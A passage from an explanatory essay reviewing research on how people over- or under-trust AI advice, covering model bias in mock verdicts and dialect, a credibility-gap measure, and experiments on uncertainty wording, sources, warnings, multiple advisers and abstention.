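GPT-4o seems to have convicted less often than people mostly because it required much stronger proof, not because the examiner was believed less. After the examiner stated plainly that the bullet came from the defendant's gun, people put the chance that the defendant had fired the shot at 69% on average, and GPT-4o put it at 62%. Yet 61% of people convicted him, compared with 12% of the model's responses. The stricter standard may be a better reading of "beyond reasonable doubt", but it isn't evidence of better judgement about witnesses.

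The comparison also somewhat favours the model, because it was shown parts of a report by US government advisers criticising this kind of evidence before half of its responses, and those responses were more cautious. All 5,600 verdicts concerned one case and came from one model, so they are much less varied than verdicts from 5,600 jurors would be.

Official phrasing also affected the model's verdicts. Some judges have required examiners to claim only "a reasonable degree of ballistic certainty", and the US Department of Justice has its own standard wording. Both wordings were meant to restrain examiners, but both raised GPT-4o's conviction rate from 12% to about 19%.

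### Dialect and language

A speaker's dialect can also affect how a model handles what she says. Kay and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which African American users had trouble controlling voice-activated devices unless they changed the way they spoke. The software failed to recognise their words, a step that comes before any assessment of whether they are true.

Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tested judgement more directly in a 2024 study in *Nature*. They gave language models texts in African American English and in standard American English and asked about the writers. The models matched the writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them in hypothetical trials. This is strong evidence of prejudice in those models, but the study covered only GPT-4 and older models, and a verdict doesn't directly measure how much a model believes someone.

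The language of a question can also change whose account a model repeats. In a 2023 study that Kay and colleagues describe, GPT-3.5 gave a lower death count for an airstrike on alleged Kurdish militants when asked in Turkish than when asked in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language. For Israeli airstrikes, it gave higher counts when asked in Arabic than in Hebrew. A reader who asked in only one language would have had no sign that the answer depended on the language used.

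### What a summary leaves out

People who read a summary inherit the judgements that went into it. A model might drop a complaint that it treats as implausible, or write that one patient "claims" to be breathless where it would write that another "is". A nurse who reads the summary can question what it says, but she won't know that a complaint is missing.

Suppose 200 out of 1,000 patients in each of two groups report breathlessness. The software leaves it out of 20 summaries in one group and 60 in the other, perhaps because the second group phrases it differently. Of the patients whose summaries don't mention breathlessness, 20 out of 820 in the first group reported it (2.4%), compared with 60 out of 860 in the second (7%). A nurse who treats every summary alike will miss three times as many complaints from the second group, even if she isn't prejudiced.

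To detect this, someone would have to compare the summaries with what the patients originally said, separately for each group. Checking the summaries for false statements wouldn't reveal it, because everything in them could be true.

### Measuring the deficit

Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, propose a way to measure such harms. For testimonial injustice, they take the gap between a speaker's reliability and the credibility she receives:

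Δ = |*r* − *c*|

The vertical bars remove any minus sign, so the formula alone can't distinguish a deficit from an excess. If a patient's reliability is 0.80, the gap is 0.15 whether a system treats her as right 65 times in 100 or 95 times in 100. Quaresmini and colleagues intend the formula for deficits and leave a fuller treatment of excess to later work.

An average gap can also hide how unevenly a system treats people. Suppose four patients each have a reliability of 0.90. One system gives all of them a credibility of 0.80, while another gives three of them 0.90 and the fourth 0.50. The average deficit is 0.10 in both. To tell such systems apart, Quaresmini and colleagues borrow measures of inequality from economics, including the Gini index:

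*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*c*ᵢ − *c*ⱼ| / (2*N*²*c̄*)

Here *N* is the number of people, *c̄* is their average credibility, and the sums compare every person with every other. The first system scores 0, which means perfect equality, and the second scores about 0.09. But a system that gave all four patients a credibility of 0.10 would also score 0, so the index has to be read alongside the size of the gaps.

Low overall inequality can also hide unfairness between groups. Quaresmini and colleagues simulated a social network of 100 users in two equal groups. Boosting the influence of one group made attention less unequal overall than boosting a random half of the users, but it separated the groups much more. An auditor who looked only at overall inequality would have preferred the policy that favoured one group. The simulation does not test the credibility formula, because it tracked attention and opinions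 but not whether anyone was telling the truth.

The hardest part is finding a value for *r*. Nobody had an independent measure of how reliably Kathryn reported her pain, so an auditor would have to use a substitute. Quaresmini and colleagues warn that a poor substitute can hide the harm. If a hospital calculated a patient's reliability from her risk score, a doctor who trusted the score completely would appear to have given her exactly the credibility she deserved.

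## What brings belief back into line with reliability

Suppose a chatbot answers 85 of a patient's 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and she accepts every answer. A warning then leads her to reject a fifth of the answers, but doesn't help her tell which ones are wrong. She rejects 3 of the 15 wrong answers and 17 of the 85 right ones. A better intervention might lead her to reject 10 of the wrong answers and only 5 of the right ones.

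A warning that lowers a user's belief in every answer can correct a credibility excess on average, but it creates a deficit if it goes too far, and the user still can't tell which answers to doubt. Improving the user's ability to tell reliable answers from unreliable ones reduces overreliance and adds much less underreliance than the warning does.

One way to tell the two effects apart is to subtract the share of wrong advice people follow from the share of right advice they follow. After the warning, she follows 80% of both, so the gap is zero. With the better measure, she follows 94% of the right advice and 33% of the wrong advice, a gap of 61 percentage points.

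### More information about used cars

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable or too high. Each person judged 16 listings with advice from GPT-5.1, which was right about 75% of them. Some participants saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw written explanations, separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone, or both.

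Participants rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. They therefore made the right decision about 64% of the time, compared with 75% if they had accepted all the advice. With two options, rejecting advice improves accuracy only if the advice is more likely to be wrong than right. The advice they rejected was wrong 32% of the time, compared with 25% for all the advice, so they had some ability to spot wrong advice, but too little for their rejections to improve accuracy.

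People who saw the fullest display followed 77.4% of the AI's right advice, compared with 67.8% for those who saw only the overall verdict. But they also rejected less of its wrong advice (35.4% against 43.8%). Both groups were about equally good at telling right advice from wrong. The fullest-display group followed right advice more often than wrong advice by about 13 percentage points, compared with 12 for the verdict-only group. The fullest-display group scored higher (66.9% against 61.8%) because they followed the AI more often and it was usually right. If the AI had been right less than about 47% of the time, the same behavior would have given them lower scores than the verdict-only group.

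Showing people the separate verdicts changed their behaviour only when the verdicts agreed. On those listings, it raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut rejection of incorrect advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. But agreement was not evidence that the advice was correct, because the researchers had chosen listings on which the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model.

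Showing conflicting verdicts made almost no difference. Participants had no reason to think a conflict signalled a mistake, and in this experiment it didn't. In a real system it might, and people who knew that could perhaps make better use of conflicting verdicts.

### Uncertainty in the model's own words

A model could show users which answers to doubt by wording them less confidently, and people respond to such wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time and "I am certain it's" 96% of the time.

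These large effects help only if the wording matches the model's chance of being right. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedging made people less confident and less willing to accept answers, but no more accurate. When Steyvers and colleagues instead rewrote explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, according to Blanchard and colleagues.

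More detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily help. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with prepared answers from a model, half of them wrong. Some participants saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, and some saw uncertain words shaded red. A control group saw none of these.

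The shaded words made people agree with the model more. The diagram made them check other sources less, perhaps because they relied on its scores instead. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, although the questions may have been too hard for any display to help much.

Another problem with shading is that the probability of a word isn't the probability that a claim is true. A model may split its probability between "dangerous" and "unsafe" when either would be correct, and still assign a high probability to a wrong dose.

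In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's confidence in their decisions was only slightly higher when the AI was more certain (about 5.9 versus 5.6 on a seven-point scale). Explaining the AI's uncertainty made no detectable difference to their confidence.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

An explanation could expose faulty reasoning, and a source gives users something to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in an experiment with 308 people. Participants answered hard two-option questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from an imaginary model called Theta, which gave wrong answers half the time. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

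| Shown with Theta's answer | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

Two of the gaps are negative because the researchers picked questions most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its right ones. Explanations made people accept more answers of both kinds. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as a good remedy should.

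The best display depends on how reliable the model is. With Theta, people did best with sources alone, getting 52.6% of the questions right. If they behaved the same way with a model that was right 90% of the time, they would do better with both sources and explanations (74%) than with sources alone (69%). The explanations would still make them miss more of the model's mistakes, but the model would make few mistakes.

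Most participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Part of that difference may be because careful people are more likely to open sources. All the sources were real and most were accurate, which isn't true of every chatbot's citations. Sources also raised people's confidence when Theta was wrong, so bad sources might do harm.

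Three of Theta's wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted the self-contradictory answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The difference may partly reflect the questions themselves, since only three had self-contradictory explanations. But people still usually accepted the self-contradictory answers, so software that highlights contradictions could be useful.

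### Making people think first

Medicine and aviation have long used checklists and compulsory pauses to interrupt snap judgements. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested them on people making decisions about nutrition with AI suggestions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that the measures reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but that people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

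A simple version makes people answer before they see the advice, as most experiments on AI advice already do.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three further measures on 400 people, who all answered before seeing any advice. One group saw a disclaimer after each piece of advice, reminding them to verify it. Another saw highlights on words that the model had been unsure of. A third got an argument that implied an answer without stating it. The table shows the results for hard questions from a US law school admission test, in cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

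| Measure | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| Implied answer | 58% | 37% | 21 |

Only the disclaimer clearly improved people's ability to tell reliable testimony from unreliable testimony. The other two measures reduced overreliance, but there is only weak evidence that they did more than make people warier.

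None of the three improved discrimination when people guessed how many beans or sweets were in a jar. In that task, the implied answer left out the last step of the model's calculation, so people had to finish it themselves. The share of helpful advice that moved their guesses at all fell from 91% to 67%. Some probably decided the advice wasn't worth the effort.

Forcing can also backfire. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research suggesting that it may sometimes worsen automation bias, and mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors, who can become so used to interruptions that they ignore them.

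Payment combined with immediate feedback made people better at telling correct answers from wrong ones in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, but a patient at home seldom finds out straight away whether an answer was correct.

### Warnings and what makes people check

A general warning is easy to add, but Blanchard and colleagues find only weak and mixed evidence that it works. In a randomised trial by Yavuz Selim Kıyak and colleagues, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. In another experiment, warning people about AI as a source made them more sceptical of it in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims.

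The same disclaimer appears beside right and wrong answers, so it can't show which ones to doubt. It can only prompt people to use knowledge or evidence they already have. This may be why it helped with the law school questions, where careful rereading can reveal a mistake. A patient who rereads an answer about drug interactions may learn nothing. The participants saw the disclaimer only a few times, and Bo and colleagues caution that people may learn to ignore it over time.

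Warnings about where an AI system tends to fail look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which such warnings helped people catch a system's errors in three fields. If the patient knew that her chatbot often got children's doses wrong, she could check only those.

Blanchard and colleagues focus mainly on AI advisers that organisations offer as their own, such as a hospital's or an airline's chatbot. They describe two things that might make someone check an answer. She may notice something odd in it, such as a contradiction or a clash with what she already knows. Or she may recognise that it belongs to a risky category, such as doses, citations or policy rules, even if it looks normal.

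Recognising risky categories of content could help people catch fluent mistakes, but none of the reviewed studies compared different kinds of content, so it isn't clear how often recognising a risky category makes people check. Most of the studies also recorded only reliance, so they can't show whether a warning failed because people ignored it or because they checked and missed the mistake. A company would need to fix these two problems differently. A button like Liao and Sundar's at least records whether someone tried to check.

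The organisation behind an adviser can also discourage people from checking its advice by advertising the adviser as reliable. The US Federal Trade Commission required the company DoNotPay to pay $193,000 for claiming without evidence that its chatbot was equivalent to a human lawyer.

### Asking several AI advisers

A second adviser can reveal a mistake by disagreeing with the first. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested this with 348 people. Each participant made 50 predictions of one kind: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. After answering, they saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers and could change their answer. Each adviser was right in 70% of cases.

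People with three advisers did better than those with one on the income task (73.7% against 70.6%) and the dating task (a median of 68% against 64%), but not clearly better on the reoffending task. People with five advisers did not do significantly better than those with one on any of the tasks.

If the advisers' mistakes had been independent, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. These advisers were decision trees, simple models that sort cases by a series of questions. The researchers had built them from the same data, so the trees probably shared some mistakes, which limits how much extra advisers can help.

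Participants followed a panel of advisers much more often when it was unanimous, largely regardless of whether it was right. Among those predicting income with three advisers, people who disagreed with a unanimous panel switched to its answer 90% of the time when it was right and 79% when it was wrong. When the panel split two to one, they switched to the majority's answer 46% of the time when it was right and 40% when it was wrong.

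That could still be sensible, because unanimous panels were usually right in this experiment. But in the used-car experiment, agreement between the two verdicts was no evidence that they were right. A user can't tell which situation she is in unless someone has measured how often her advisers make the same mistakes.

People were less likely to adopt the majority's answer when one adviser in a panel of five dissented. In the reoffending task, people who disagreed with the majority switched to its answer 67% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 38% of the time when one adviser dissented. But when the panel split three to two, the advice no longer improved people's accuracy, and they tended to become less confident. Tsuchiya and Baba think people found the near-even splits confusing.

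### Models that decline to answer

A model that declines to answer when it is unsure can reduce a credibility excess without changing what the user thinks of it. Suppose a chatbot answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and its user treats it as right 80% of the time. If it declines 20 of the questions, 15 of which it would have got wrong, it answers 65 of the remaining 80 correctly, or 81%. This removes the 10-point excess, but the user loses five correct answers.

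This works only if she keeps believing the answers it does give. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do. Participants made personal finance decisions with an AI that either advised on every decision or stayed silent on some, and the researchers told people about this selective policy. The silences were random and the advice was always sound, so any difference in acceptance came from how people reacted to the silences.

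People who considered themselves financial experts accepted more of the AI's advice when it gave advice selectively, while other people tended to accept less. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of comparing the AI's advice with one's own judgement. When the AI stayed silent, self-described experts had less comparing to do, but the others still had to make a difficult decision, now without help.

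A less confident user could therefore develop a credibility deficit toward the model just as it becomes more reliable. The experiment measured how expert people felt rather than how much they knew, so some of those who accepted more advice may not have been experts.

### Who has to do the work

The remedies differ in how much they ask of the person using the AI.

| Remedy | User's part | Developer's or institution's part |
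|---|---|---|
| Stated uncertainty | Notice the wording and adjust | Match the wording to the model's accuracy |
| Sources | Open them and read them | Ensure that they are real and support the answer |
| Answering first or pausing | Make the effort every time | Build in the step and tolerate complaints |
| General warning | Work out what to doubt | Add a sentence |
| Specific warning | Remember which questions are risky | Test each subject and publish the weak areas |
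| Several advisers | Weigh their disagreements | Find advisers that make different mistakes |
| Declining to answer | Look elsewhere for an answer | Train the model to recognise its limits |

A general warning leaves nearly all the checking to users, but developers and institutions can do more of it. For example, an institution can connect its chatbot to documents it has checked, or have staff review some answers before users see them.

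Legal responsibility gives institutions a reason to keep people's trust in a system in line with its reliability. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case, the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading answer, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Reforming the legal presumption that computers work correctly could similarly require prosecutors to show that the software they rely on is reliable.

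There is little evidence from outside the laboratory about how well these remedies work. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used laypeople or crowd workers, and about a third used simulated AI. Blanchard and colleagues say that field studies of organisations' own advisers are rare.

Bo and colleagues cite a classroom study in which disclaimers reduced students' reliance on a model's wrong guidance. In a field experiment at Boston Consulting Group, some consultants received training in prompting an AI system. Blanchard and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that even experts may struggle to identify tasks that AI does badly. Users of AVA-AI took its frequent refusals to answer as a sign that it wasn't very capable.

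People may stop using advice that demands too much of them. Wolczynski and colleagues describe a field study of radiologists in three hospital departments who used AI tools for diagnosis. In two of the departments, the radiologists found reconciling the AI's findings with their own so demanding that they stopped using the AI in their final judgements.
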